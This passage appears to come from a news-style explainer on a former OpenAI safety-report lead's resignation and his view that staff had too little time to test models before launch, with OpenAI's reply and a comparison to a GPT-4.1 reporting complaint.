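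OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices and that it slows down when necessary, as Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

Robinson's criticism differs from the complaint about GPT-4.1 because OpenAI published reports for the launches he worked on, and he still thought the company was not careful enough. This is one former employee's account, but he was well placed to know how OpenAI prepared its reports. If he is right, the public will learn more about a model if the law requires OpenAI to publish a report on launch day, but staff will have no more time to test it.
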